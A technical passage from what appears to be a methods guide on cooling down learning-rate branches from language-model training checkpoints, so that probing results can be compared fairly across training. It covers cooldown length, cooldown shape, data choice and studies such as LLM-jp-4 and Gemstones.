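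The choice of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ needs more care than the reset. When Dremov and colleagues raised $\beta_1$ from 0.9 to about 0.97 and $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to about 0.985, their worst cooldown shape did almost as well as the best had with the original values. Changing these constants between branches could easily create a trend in the cooled curve.

If a released checkpoint comes without optimizer state, running AdamW at a learning rate of zero before the cooldown can rebuild it. The running averages fill with current gradients, and the weights don't change because $\eta$ multiplies the whole update, including the weight decay. About 100 steps are enough for $\beta_2 = 0.95$, but a value of 0.999 needs several thousand. If only some checkpoints in a series have their optimizer state, it is fairest to discard it for all of them and rebuild it the same way for each.

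### Which text to cool on

The branch can train on the batches that the trunk uses next. The branch's final checkpoint and the trunk's checkpoint $K$ steps after the branch point have then processed the same text in the same order, and differ only in the learning rates used. A later section uses this comparison to separate the effect of the falling learning rate from that of the additional text.

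Alternatively, every branch can train on the same data set. This helps when the trunk's text changes during training, because otherwise each branch finishes on a different kind of text. However, the trunk then no longer provides a matching checkpoint, so the researcher has to train a second copy on the common text at a constant learning rate to replace it. The common text should also be new to the trunk, or branches from late checkpoints will have already trained on it when branches from early ones have not.

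I would replay the trunk's batches when its data are well shuffled, and use a common set when the mixture changed or nobody recorded the order. In both cases, the cooldown text must not include the probe's test sentences.

The choice matters because a network predicts the text it trained on recently better than older training text. Dremov and colleagues measured a trained network's perplexity on each of its training batches, in their original order. Before the cooldown, the network predicted its most recent batches markedly better than earlier ones, and this advantage ended abruptly where its training had stopped. For the cooled networks, perplexity dipped and then rose again for the last batches. The learning rate was close to zero by then, so those batches hardly changed the weights.

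The one-weight model from the previous section gives the same pattern. The particular error from the batch at step $k$ enters the final weight multiplied, apart from its sign, by

$$c_k = \eta_k \prod_{j=k+1}^{K-1}(1-\eta_j d).$$

At a constant rate, $c_k$ is largest for the last batch, since no later step has begun to erase it. In a straight-line cooldown from $\eta$ to zero, a late batch has a small $\eta_k$ and an early one has many later steps to shrink it, so the maximum lies between them, at the point where

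$$\eta_k \approx \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{dK}}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $d = 1$ and $K = 1{,}000$, the most influential batch comes nine tenths of the way through the cooldown, when the rate has dropped to 0.01. Its factor is about 0.006, against 0.1 for the last batch of a constant-rate run. In flat directions, where $d\eta K$ is below 1, the most influential batch is at the start of the cooldown. Cooling therefore reduces the influence of recent text and shifts its peak to an earlier part of the branch, but doesn't remove it.

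A branch that happens to finish on a stretch of legal documents could easily mislead a probing study. Its network may represent legal vocabulary more distinctly than its neighbours do, which would put a bump in the cooled curve at that point. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, tested how much the choice of text can matter when they were planning the data for a Japanese language model. They continued training from one checkpoint for 210 billion tokens on eight different mixtures. Of the five changes they combined in these mixtures, only added mathematical web text clearly raised the average score on one of their two benchmark collections. On the other, none had a clear effect. Moderate differences in text may therefore have little effect on a broad average, although a probe for one narrow property could react more strongly.

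### Trunks whose learning rate was already changing

The procedure works most cleanly on a trunk with a constant learning rate. Many public checkpoints come from cosine runs instead.

The least disruptive way to cool such a checkpoint is to continue training while lowering the learning rate from its current value to zero. All the cooled copies then end at the same rate but start from different ones. For OLMo-2-7B, the last checkpoint that Li and Subramani probed had 39% of the learning rate of the first. In the one-weight model, the excess loss is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so a cooldown has only about 39% as much noise to remove at the last checkpoint as at the first. The raw and cooled curves would therefore draw closer together along the run even if the network's features never changed.

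The branches also travel different distances along the valley. The late branch would need about 2.6 times as many steps to go as far as the early one, but it would then process 2.6 times as much text, which is a new difference between them. The trunk's later checkpoint can't serve as a constant-rate comparison because the trunk's learning rate kept falling too. That comparison needs an extra branch with its learning rate held constant.

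The researcher can instead raise the learning rate to a common value first. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* notes that raising it again after a cosine decay makes the loss jump, and that training recovers slowly. It also cites evidence that the network forgets some of what it had learned, although a careful schedule can reduce the damage. Raising the rate makes the treatment of the branches more uniform, but it moves late checkpoints further from the networks the researcher set out to study.

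Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) chose a common rate in *Latent Taxonomies*. They studied whether a language model does category-based property induction more readily after longer pretraining. This kind of induction extends a fact about one thing to others of its kind. For example, someone who hears that robins have a certain bone is more likely to expect it in sparrows than in whales.

They invented eight entities with nonsense names, arranged them in a family tree, and wrote sentences that gave close relatives many of the same nonsense properties. For 5,000 steps, they put these sentences into four of the 32 text sequences in every batch. The model learned a further property $P$ for one entity, but never for that entity's closest relative, $E$. It also learned control properties $C_1,\dots,C_6$, each for one of the six entities outside this pair. Averaged over twelve sentence patterns,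 the score is

$$\text{induction advantage} = \log p(P \mid E) - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\log p(C_i \mid E),$$

which is positive when the model expects $E$ to share its sibling's property more than a stranger's.

Sobotka and colleagues ran this experiment on Pythia-160M checkpoints between steps 0 and 143,000, and on OLMo-2-1B checkpoints between steps 0 and 1.9 million. In most of their other experiments, each checkpoint kept the learning rate it had reached on its cosine schedule. Here they used 3 × 10⁻⁴ for every Pythia checkpoint and 4 × 10⁻⁴ for every OLMo checkpoint, because otherwise later checkpoints would have learned the new facts with a lower learning rate, making the comparison unfair. With a few exceptions, later checkpoints showed a larger induction advantage.

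The branches in this study never cool down. Thousands of steps at one learning rate should replace the old noise in the steep directions with noise of a common size, which makes the checkpoints comparable but leaves them all noisy. A cooldown removes most of that noise. The study's score also comes from the model's predictions, whereas a probing study would fit a new classifier. Late checkpoints had their rate raised without warmup, which may have disturbed them more than early ones. Such a disturbance seems more likely to weaken the trend than to produce it, but confirming this would require a repeat with a gradual rise.

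The same study reports that larger models show a smaller induction advantage when the amount of data is fixed. For that comparison, each model kept the learning rate of its own original run, so the finding lacks the learning-rate control used for the result about checkpoint age.

When Sobotka and colleagues stopped supplying the invented facts, both the memory of them and the induction advantage decayed within a few hundred steps. A branch can therefore erase something the network recently learned from a few texts if the branch's data no longer support it. To save compute, they also used batches of 32 sequences instead of the original Pythia run's 1,024, which gives the gradient roughly 32 times the noise variance. In a repeat at the original size, the main results kept their order but changed in magnitude. The invented facts also made up a much smaller share of the text in that repeat, so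 batch size may not explain the whole change. Using the trunk's batch size for the cooldown avoids this mismatch.

Checkpoints from the warmup are harder to treat, because a cooldown of ordinary length can be much longer than the training before it. If a checkpoint at step 1,000 is branched for 100,000 steps, 99% of the final network's training happens in the branch, so its probe score doesn't describe the network at step 1,000. The branch could be kept very short, but the learning rate is still rising during warmup and the network is changing fast. It may be simplest to show only the raw scores for this stage, or to train a few very short runs from scratch, each with a complete schedule.

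### LLM-jp-4

The 8.6-billion-weight version of LLM-jp-4, released by a Japanese research collaboration, is a full-scale example of the branching procedure. Liu and colleagues chose a warmup-stable-decay schedule partly because they expected to compare checkpoints at several token counts.

The trunk warmed up for 2,000 steps and then stayed at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Each step used 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. When the team wanted a finished model, they forked the run and lowered the rate to zero on the fork alone, along the $1-\sqrt{x}$ curve and over 100,000 steps. They made three such branches during the first phase of training. The starting points below follow from the end points and the length of the decay:

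| Branch | Starts near | Ends near | Cooldown as a share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| decay1m | 1.9 trillion tokens | 2.1 trillion tokens | 10% |
| decay2m | 4.0 trillion tokens | 4.2 trillion tokens | 5% |
| decay3m | 6.1 trillion tokens | 6.3 trillion tokens | 3.3% |

The team tracked scores on two collections of benchmarks, llm-jp-eval and Swallow. Scores on the trunk rose steadily over trillions of tokens, while scores in all three branches rose rapidly once the decay began. Each branch also processed 210 billion more tokens, but the trunk's steady progress makes it unlikely that the extra text alone caused the sudden change. Liu and colleagues kept the third branch as the finished model of the first phase.

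The second phase used more mathematics and code, and batches four times as large. Scores in this phase climbed gradually until the learning rate began to fall at about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply, especially on a set of hard reasoning tasks and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The data mixture did not change then, so the falling learning rate is the likelier cause. A series of cooled copies spanning both phases would be harder to interpret, because the text and the batch size changed between phases.

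These are benchmark scores, and a newly fitted probe may gain less. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, a model with about a billion weights improved on some benchmarks when its cooldown began, but not on others.

### Cooled checkpoints that anyone can download

The Gemstones, 22 language models with 50 million to 2 billion weights, come with cooled copies. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained the trunks at a constant learning rate for 350 billion tokens. They started a branch from the checkpoint at every 10 billion tokens, up to 100 billion, and lowered the rate linearly to zero. Each branch ran for another 10% of the tokens its checkpoint had already processed, so the cooled copies end at 11, 22 and so on up to 110 billion tokens.

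The team published these copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The team's collection page, tomg-group-umd's *gemstone models*, lists the cooled versions under names ending in "_cooldown". According to the page for one of the smaller networks, tomg-group-umd's *Gemstone-768x3_cooldown*, each saved version is labeled with two numbers, the step at which its cooldown began and the step it had reached. A researcher can therefore probe raw and cooled networks from the same trunk while training only the probes.

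McLeish and colleagues made the copies to study scaling laws, which among other things predict how large a network should be for a given amount of computing. They estimated the exponent in

$$\text{best number of weights} = \text{constant} \times \text{computing}^{\,\text{exponent}}.$$

One fitting method gave an exponent of 0.50 for raw checkpoints up to 100 billion tokens and 0.60 for the cooled ones. Another method gave 0.70 for both. Whether cooling changes the conclusions drawn from probes may well depend on the analysis too.

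The trunks have a checkpoint every 2 billion tokens, so only the cooled copies that end at 22, 44, 66, 88 and 110 billion tokens can be compared with a raw checkpoint at exactly the same token count. For the other five, the nearest trunk checkpoints are a billion tokens earlier and later.

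## Choosing the length and shape of the cooldown

The cooldown needs to be long enough to remove most of the trunk's noise from the weights, but short enough that the branch still represents the checkpoint it came from despite the new training. No formula gives the right length for a large network, but we can see the effect of extra steps in the one-weight model.

### Which errors a cooldown can remove

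Suppose the weight is a distance $e_0$ from the minimum when the cooldown begins. Leaving new noise aside, each step multiplies this error by $1-\eta_k d$, so after $K$ steps

$$e_K = e_0\prod_{k=0}^{K-1}(1-\eta_k d) \approx e_0\exp\left(-d\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\eta_k\right),$$

provided that every $\eta_k d$ is small. The share of the error that remains depends only on the curvature $d$ and the sum of the learning rates. A straight-line cooldown from $\eta$ to zero has an average rate of $\eta/2$, so it multiplies the error by about $\exp(-\eta dK/2)$. The $1-\sqrt{x}$ shape, where $x$ is the fraction of the cooldown completed, has an average rate of $\eta/3$ and multiplies the error by about $\exp(-\eta dK/3)$.

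With $\eta = 0.1$, these shares of the initial error remain:

| Curvature $d$ | Straight line, 100 steps | $1-\sqrt{x}$, 100 steps | Straight line, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 3.6% | practically none |
| 0.1 | 61% | 72% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 97% | 61% |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 95% |

A straight-line cooldown halves the error in directions with curvature $d \approx 1.4/(\eta K)$. A cooldown with ten times as many steps therefore halves the error in directions that are ten times flatter. A cooldown changes almost nothing in the flattest directions. This suits a probing study, because the trunk's lasting progress lies along them. By the same formula, a trunk trained at half the learning rate needs a cooldown twice as long to remove the same errors.

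AdamW differs from this model because it divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If those gradients are mostly noise of a steady size $s$, this roughly replaces $\eta$ with $\eta/s$ and leaves the formula otherwise unchanged. But the noise differs between weights and changes during training, so a steep direction with noisy gradients may settle no faster than a flatter, less noisy one. The formula also omits $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, which mattered about as much as the cooldown's shape in Dremov and colleagues' experiments.

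Weight decay adds a contraction of $\exp(-\omega\sum\eta_k)$, regardless of curvature. For the first-phase branches of the 8.6-billion-weight LLM-jp-4, for example, Liu and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 and lowered the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ over 100,000 steps, which gives $\sum\eta_k \approx 10$. A weight that received no gradient during that cooldown would shrink to about 37% of its value. The step counts in the table therefore don't carry over to a language model. The expectation that a longer cooldown settles flatter directions is more likely to hold.

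### A fixed length or a proportional one

The simplest rule is to give every branch the same number of steps. Liu and colleagues did this in the first phase of LLM-jp-4, where each of the three branches made up between 3.3% and 10% of its network's training.

The alternative is to lengthen the cooldown as training goes on. If the cooldown is to be a fraction $c$ of all the steps the final network has taken, a branch that starts at step $k$ must end at

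$$\frac{k}{1-c}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad K = \frac{ck}{1-c}.$$

Sartor and Mentasti (2026), in *Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries*, used this rule on networks that infer the properties of pairs of stars from simulated gravitational-wave data. They saved the complete training state every four epochs of a 64-epoch run and, with $c = 0.2$, started branches at epochs 4, 8, 16 and 32, which ended at epochs 5, 10, 20 and 40. They aimed to get the results of four shorter runs with only the cooldowns as extra training. For three of their six problems, the network they evaluate in detail is the branch from epoch 32. The Gemstones branches follow the same rule with $c$ at about 0.09, since each ran for another 10% of the tokens its checkpoint had processed.

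The next table compares a fixed 10,000-step cooldown with the proportional rule at $c = 0.2$. "Error left" is the error remaining in a direction where 10,000 steps of cooling remove half the initial error.

| Branch from step | Fixed: share of all steps | Fixed: error left | Proportional: steps | Proportional: share of all steps | Proportional: error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 50% | 2,500 | 20% | 84% |
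| 40,000 | 20% | 50% | 10,000 | 20% | 50% |
| 200,000 | 4.8% | 50% | 50,000 | 20% | 3% |

If every cooldown has the same length, every branch gets the same summed learning rate and the same amount of extra text, so directions of equal curvature settle equally well in each. But a 10,000-step cooldown doubles the training of a checkpoint taken at step 10,000, when networks are still learning quickly, and adds only 5% to one taken at step 200,000. If the property becomes easier to decode with training, this raises the early end of the cooled curve and makes the later rise look too small.

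A proportional length keeps the cooldown's share of training constant, as in a series of complete warmup-stable-decay runs of different lengths. Late branches then get longer cooldowns and end up with much less noise than early ones. If noise in moderately flat directions hides a property from the probe, the cooled curve can rise only because the longer cooldowns remove more of that noise. If a long cooldown damages the property, a risk discussed in a later section, the curve would bend downward instead.

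Even the proportional rule doesn't exactly reproduce a shorter run, because every branch keeps the full run's warmup. Sartor and Mentasti warm up over the first 2% of the 64 epochs, or about 1.3 epochs. That warmup is about a quarter of the training for the branch that ends at epoch 5, whereas a run planned for five epochs would have warmed up for a tenth of an epoch.

If the batch size changes, a fixed cooldown length also has to be specified in either steps or tokens. In the second phase of LLM-jp-4, the cooldown had half as many steps as in the first but processed twice as much text, because the batches were four times as large. The contraction formula uses the number of steps, but the amount of new material a network can learn from depends more on the number of tokens.

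A fixed cooldown length seems the better default for comparing checkpoints, because it treats them all the same. The proportional rule is better for estimating what complete runs of different lengths would have learned. Cooling the earliest and latest checkpoints under both rules is a good check, since a trend that appears under only one may come from the rule itself.

### Experiments on length

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* tests cooldown length most systematically. In a model with 124 million weights, the cooled network began to outperform one trained on a cosine schedule when the cooldown reached between 10% and 20% of all steps. Lengthening it beyond about 20% helped little. In a model with 210 million weights, final perplexity plotted against cooldown length was roughly a parabola, so very long cooldowns lost some of the improvement.

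Longer runs needed a smaller share of their steps for the cooldown to match the cosine schedule. In a run of 200,000 steps (about 20 billion tokens), a $1-\sqrt{x}$ cooldown of 10,000 steps (only 5% of the run) almost matched it. The researchers suggest that a smaller share is enough if the absolute number of steps is large enough. This is evidence against a fixed 20% share, and it suggests that a strictly proportional rule makes cooldowns from late checkpoints longer than a good loss requires.

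Grigorev (2026), in *IMU-1*, a report on training a small language model efficiently, tested the length on a network with 70 million weights. Every run lasted 9,000 steps and used the $1-\sqrt{x}$ shape:

| Share of steps in the cooldown | Final training loss |
|---|---|
| none | 3.188 |
| 10% | 3.234 |
| 20% | 3.125 |
| 30% | 3.172 |

A cosine schedule also reached 3.125. Grigorev concludes that 10% is too short and that 30% may overshoot, but this doesn't explain why a short cooldown did worse than none. That result contradicts both the one-weight model and the steep drops in loss that other groups see as soon as the learning rate starts to fall. Grigorev reports no repeat runs, so part of the pattern may be chance. The losses are also all multiples of 1/64, the spacing between neighbouring values near 3 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. If the training program logged them in that format,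 rounding could have moved each one by up to 0.008. That is too little to explain the odd result at 10%, but it means the tie with the cosine schedule may not be exact. The experiment weakly supports a length near 20% and provides little evidence about shorter or longer cooldowns.

Before training LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues ran a proxy model, which stood in for the final one, for up to 500,000 steps, or about 2 trillion tokens. They varied the length of the cooldown and the learning rate at which it ended. At the scale of 100,000 steps, a cooldown of 20,000 steps beat the cosine schedule on loss. At 500,000 steps, long cooldowns beat it on both loss and combined Japanese and English benchmarks, and results kept improving as the cooldown got longer, up to the longest they tested. They don't give scores for these comparisons, so the size of the gain is unclear.

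Benchmark scores don't always improve when the loss does. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, lengthening the cooldown of a model with about a billion weights from 5% to 20% of training did not necessarily raise its scores.

In the experiments that fixed the total number of steps, a longer cooldown left fewer steps at the constant rate, so the best length balanced progress at a high rate against settling at a low one. In a probing study, each branch starts from an existing checkpoint, so every extra step of cooling adds training, and the loss may keep falling as the branch gets longer. A researcher who picked the length with the lowest loss could then end up with very long branches that represent their checkpoints poorly.

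### Shape

The sum of the learning rates determines how much old error a cooldown removes, but the noise it leaves in steep directions depends mostly on the last part of the schedule. The table below applies the one-weight model to six shapes that Dremov and colleagues tested, with $\eta = 0.1$, $d = 1$ and $K = 1{,}000$. The last column gives the weight's final variance divided by its final variance under a straight-line cooldown.

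| Shape | Rate as a share of the trunk's | Average share | Noise left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $1-x$ | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Cosine | $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\cos\pi x)$ | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Mirror cosine | $2(1-x)-\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\cos\pi x)$ | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| Square | $1-x^2$ | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Square root | $1-\sqrt{x}$ | 0.33 | 0.7 |
| Lowered linear 0.7 | $0.7(1-x)$ | 0.35 | 0.8 |

The lowered linear shape drops immediately to 70% of the trunk's rate and then follows a straight line to zero. The square shape keeps the rate high until late, so it moves the weights furthest along the valley but leaves little time for the noise from the last updates to fade. The square-root shape falls fast at the start and spends most of the cooldown at low rates, so it makes less progress but ends with about half the noise of the square shape.

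Dremov and colleagues measured a trade-off of this kind in a real network. They trained a model with 210 million weights at a constant rate for 26,400 steps, then cooled copies of it for 6,600 steps. For each shape they made nine copies, which trained on the same text in nine different orders. If $m_i$ is the network from order $i$, $\bar m$ is the network whose weights are the average of the nine, and $L$ is the loss on held-out text, then

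$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_i L(m_i) - L(m^*) = \underbrace{L(\bar m)-L(m^*)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{9}\sum_i L(m_i) - L(\bar m)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Here $m^*$ is a better reference network, which they made by cooling nine more copies for 33,000 steps on the same portion of text, with repetitions, and averaging their weights. The bias is how far the average network falls short of this reference. The variance is the part of a single network's loss that comes from training on one particular order of the text. On a quadratic loss with one weight, the variance term is exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ times the variance of the weight, so the last column of the table is its counterpart in the simple model.

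Among the lowered linear shapes, starting at a lower rate reduced the variance and raised the bias, as expected. The square and mirror cosine shapes had high variance, as in the table. The $1-\sqrt{x}$ and lowered linear 0.7 shapes had the lowest sums of bias and variance, and their curves lie close together. Lowered linear 0.7 had slightly better perplexity, and Dremov and colleagues conclude that nothing is special about the square root. They found the same general pattern in a 60-million-weight model and on a second text dataset.

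The choice among good shapes matters less. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* reports that $1-\sqrt{x}$ consistently achieved lower loss than a straight line, with a larger gap in longer runs. On benchmarks of the billion-weight model, the two shapes scored 46.23 and 46.20. Replacing the square root with a lower power made a marginal difference until the power fell to 0.2 or 0.1, where the learning rate is very low for most of the cooldown.

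Variance tends to be more harmful than bias in a probing study. A researcher usually cools each checkpoint once, so variance appears as scatter between neighbouring points on the cooled curve. A bias of similar size in every branch shifts the whole curve without changing its form. This favours low-variance cooldown shapes, although the bias may well differ between early and late branches.

The preferred cooldown shape changes if the researcher cools a checkpoint several times and averages the resulting weights, because averaging cancels much of the variance. When Dremov and colleagues averaged four branches trained on separate portions of text, the high-variance, low-bias shapes did best. A single longer run on all four portions still had a lower loss than any of the averages.

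### Ending at zero or at a floor

Some schedules stop at a minimum learning rate, often a tenth of the peak. In the one-weight model with $\eta = 0.1$ and $d = 1$, a weight that has settled at this minimum rate has about 10% of the trunk's noise variance. A linear cooldown to zero over 1,000 steps leaves about 8%, because its last steps are too small to remove the remaining noise. Over 10,000 steps, it leaves less than 3%. Decaying to zero therefore helps mainly when the cooldown is long.

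In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, the length of the cooldown mattered much more than whether it ended at zero or at the cosine schedule's minimum. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* reports that ending a cosine schedule at zero instead of at 10% of the peak learning rate improved the loss, but the billion-weight model's average over eight benchmarks was slightly lower (45.88 against 46.26). The researchers suspect that the network stopped improving too early.

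That difference is too small to be strong evidence. The researchers cut large benchmarks down to 1,000 questions, so an average over eight benchmarks has a standard error of around half a point. The error is somewhat smaller for a difference between two networks that answer the same questions. Both cooldowns that went to zero also scored almost exactly as well as the cosine schedule that stopped at 10%. The evidence doesn't show that reaching zero is itself harmful.

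A floor, or nonzero final learning rate, makes sense when training will continue. In Grigorev's full-size model, the second and third stages of training end at 25% and 33% of their peak rates. A network about to continue training may not need to settle completely, but a branch made only for probing has no next stage. Decaying to zero also makes it easier to treat all branches the same way. If the trunk follows a cosine schedule and every branch stops at a tenth of its starting rate, early branches end at a higher rate than late ones and keep more noise. Researchers who prefer a floor can avoid this by setting the same absolute final rate for all branches.

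### A pilot with the probes themselves

None of these papers used probe scores to choose a cooldown. Dremov and colleagues judged shapes by held-out loss and left the effect on the model's behaviour to future work. Liu and colleagues also considered benchmarks. Sartor and Mentasti took their schedule from work on language models without testing alternatives. A $1-\sqrt{x}$ cooldown to zero is a reasonable starting point, but its length needs to be tested on the property under study.

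A researcher can choose the cooldown length with a small pilot. They cool an early, a middle and a late checkpoint at several lengths, doubling the length each time. Every length needs its own branch from the original checkpoint, because the first 1,000 steps of a long cooldown have higher learning rates than a 1,000-step cooldown. The researcher then fits new probes to all the cooled networks, compares the results across checkpoints, and chooses the shortest length beyond which the differences between checkpoints stop changing.

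Here is an invented example, with checkpoints from steps 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000:

| Cooldown steps | Early | Middle | Late | Middle − early | Late − early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 8,000 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 16,000 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

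The scores never level off as the cooldown gets longer, because longer branches also train on more text. The differences between checkpoints stop changing at 4,000 steps, so that length is the best choice. With a 1,000-step cooldown, the property seems to fade between the middle and late checkpoints, but this decline disappears when the cooldown is longer.

Judging whether a difference has stopped changing requires an estimate of chance variation. The researcher can repeat one branch a few times with the text in different orders and take the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the probe scores. The change in the difference between two checkpoints from one cooldown length to the next depends on four scores. If their errors are independent, the change has a standard deviation of $2\sigma$, and changes below about $4\sigma$ could easily be chance. In the example, the late-minus-early difference grows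 by 0.02 at each of the first two doublings and then stops changing. With $\sigma = 0.004$, the threshold is 0.016, so both increases exceed it. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the threshold would be 0.04, and the researcher would need more repeats to distinguish these lengths.

The same branches also allow a comparison of the two length rules, because the checkpoints are a factor of four apart and the cooldown lengths include 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 steps. Each row of the table follows the fixed rule. The proportional rule, with $c$ at about 0.06, gives the early checkpoint 1,000 steps, the middle one 4,000 and the late one 16,000. Under this rule the scores are 0.70, 0.82 and 0.86, a rise of 0.16, compared with 0.08 under the fixed rule at 4,000 steps. In this example, half of the rise under the proportional rule comes from the growing length of the cooldown.

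Different properties and layers may settle at different cooldown lengths. If one cooled network has to serve for all of them, the cooldown must be long enough for the slowest to settle. The researcher should run the pilot on validation sentences and fix the length before cooling the remaining checkpoints, since choosing it afterwards makes it easy to favour whichever length gives the expected curve. If the differences are still changing at the longest cooldown the researcher can run, the comparison between checkpoints depends on the length, and the researcher should publish the curve for at least two lengths.

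## What changes in the representations during a cooldown

Only one experiment has used probes to track a network's internal representations through a cooldown. Dremov and colleagues fitted a linear probe to every layer every 1,000 steps and found that the probes got steadily better at predicting the next token, with the largest relative gains in the last layers. Their probes did not test for tense, word identity or any other labelled property.

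### Next-token probes at every layer

The network was their model with 210 million weights, which has 24 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. Each probe was a linear map from one layer's activations to scores for all 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary. It started from the model's current output layer, trained for 2,000 steps on 1 million tokens, and then predicted 1,000 batches of held-out text. The score was perplexity,

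$$\text{PPL} = e^{L}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i),$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct token. To compare layers, they divided each perplexity by its value at the start of the cooldown. This ratio equals $e^{L_{\text{now}}-L_{\text{start}}}$, so a 5% drop means that the loss fell by about 0.05, whatever the layer's starting level.

Dremov and colleagues suggest that deeper layers refine their features more than shallow ones late in training. They had hoped to learn what mechanistic changes a cooldown causes, but write that they "did not arrive at useful conclusions".

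The probe maps 768 numbers to 50,304 scores, so it has about 39 million weights. 1 million tokens can't determine them all, so the result depends heavily on the starting point. At the last layer, the probe starts out as the model's own readout and will roughly follow the model's perplexity, which drops sharply in a cooldown. At lower layers, the copied output layer fits the activations badly, and the short training has to correct the mismatch. Some of the difference between layers may therefore come from the initialization.

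The network also processed about 0.7 billion more tokens during the cooldown, and the experiment has no constant-rate branch for comparison. The extra text probably matters little at the last layer, because the model's own perplexity closely followed the learning rate curve with every cooldown shape that Dremov and colleagues tried. A steady benefit from more text would not produce that pattern.

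The gain can be large in the last layers even if their weights didn't change the most. Activations at layer 24 depend on the weights of all the layers below, so small changes in each layer can add up. A researcher could test this by joining the raw checkpoint's lower layers to the cooled copy's upper layers and probing the result.

The weights move less during a cooldown than before it, as expected, because the learning rate scales every update. Belloni and colleagues found much larger weight updates in the stable phase, both in a language model and in an image classifier. Dremov and colleagues compared each new gradient with the optimizer's running average of past ones. The two tended to point in opposite directions at the start of the cooldown and agreed slightly by the end, as if the weights had stopped bouncing. A small movement in the weights can still change the activations considerably,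 because the weights settle along the steep directions, to which the network's output is most sensitive.

### Rank, entropy and condition numbers

Other studies describe the shape of a network's weights or activations without fitting a probe. Most of their measures start from singular values, which give the amounts by which a matrix stretches vectors along different directions. If these are $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n$ and $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, then

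$$H = -\sum_i p_i\ln p_i, \qquad \text{effective rank} = e^{H}, \qquad \text{condition number} = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_n}.$$

$H$ is the singular-value entropy (some authors square the singular values first). A matrix with singular values 1, 1, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 4 and a condition number of 1. If the first value rises to 10, the effective rank falls to 2.2 and the condition number rises to 10. Average cosine similarity compares the directions of pairs of vectors. It is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if they are all at right angles to each other.

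Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained small language models of six sizes, from 4 to 75 million weights without the embeddings. In one comparison, the cosine schedule ended at 0, 1% or 10% of the peak learning rate. They measured both the output layer's weight matrix and the last layer's activations at the final token:

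| Measure | As the final learning rate rises from 0 to 10% of the peak |
|---|---|
| Loss | Rises |
| Effective rank of the output layer | About the same at 0 and 1%, somewhat higher at 10% |
| Cosine similarity within the output layer | Falls substantially |
| Effective rank of the activations | Falls |
| Cosine similarity of the activations | No consistent trend |

The change in the output layer's rank is probably small, since the paper describes it as consistent in the text but minimal in a caption. Kulkarni and colleagues interpret the falling cosine similarity as a sign that the vectors are converging, but by their own definition a lower value means the vectors point in more varied directions.

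These networks come from separate full runs, so comparing them is not quite the same as comparing branches of one run. Halfway through training, the learning rate is already different, at 55% of the peak on a schedule that ends at 10% and 50% on one that ends at zero. But most of the relative difference comes late, so the results are a reasonable guide to the effect of a cooldown.

In *WSM*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger network, with 16.3 billion weights, of which 1.4 billion are active for any one token. They started two branches after 10.2 trillion tokens and trained each for 400 billion more. They decayed the learning rate in one branch. In the other, they kept it constant and averaged the weights of successive checkpoints. In the weight matrices, decay sharply worsened the condition numbers and rapidly lowered the singular-value entropy of the feed-forward layers,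 which process each token separately. The averaged networks had more stable condition numbers and kept a higher entropy.

In theory, averaging should imitate decay. Let $\theta_0,\dots,\theta_k$ be successive checkpoints, with $\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - g_i$, and average them with weights $c_j$ that sum to 1. Then

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} c_j\theta_j = \theta_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i g_i, \qquad w_i = \sum_{j=i}^{k} c_j.$$

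Averaging four checkpoints equally gives the three updates between them weights of ¾, ½ and ¼, as a falling learning rate would. But the average uses the updates $g_i$ from the constant-rate run. In a real cooldown, each gradient is computed at weights that the lower learning rate has already changed slightly, so the updates differ. This could explain why decay changed the matrices in a way that averaging did not, and it suggests that a cooled copy is more than a smoothed version of its trunk.

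The two studies suggest that annealing concentrates the weight matrices on fewer directions. The effect is clear in the large network and slight, if present at all, in the small ones. In the small networks, the activations seem to spread over more directions during annealing, so a researcher who measured only the weights could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the activations.

These measures describe how many directions a matrix or a set of activations uses, and how evenly. They don't use labels, so they don't measure what information can be decoded from those directions. If a cooldown stretched one direction of the activations tenfold, their effective rank could fall sharply, but a linear probe refitted without a regularization penalty would make the same predictions as before.

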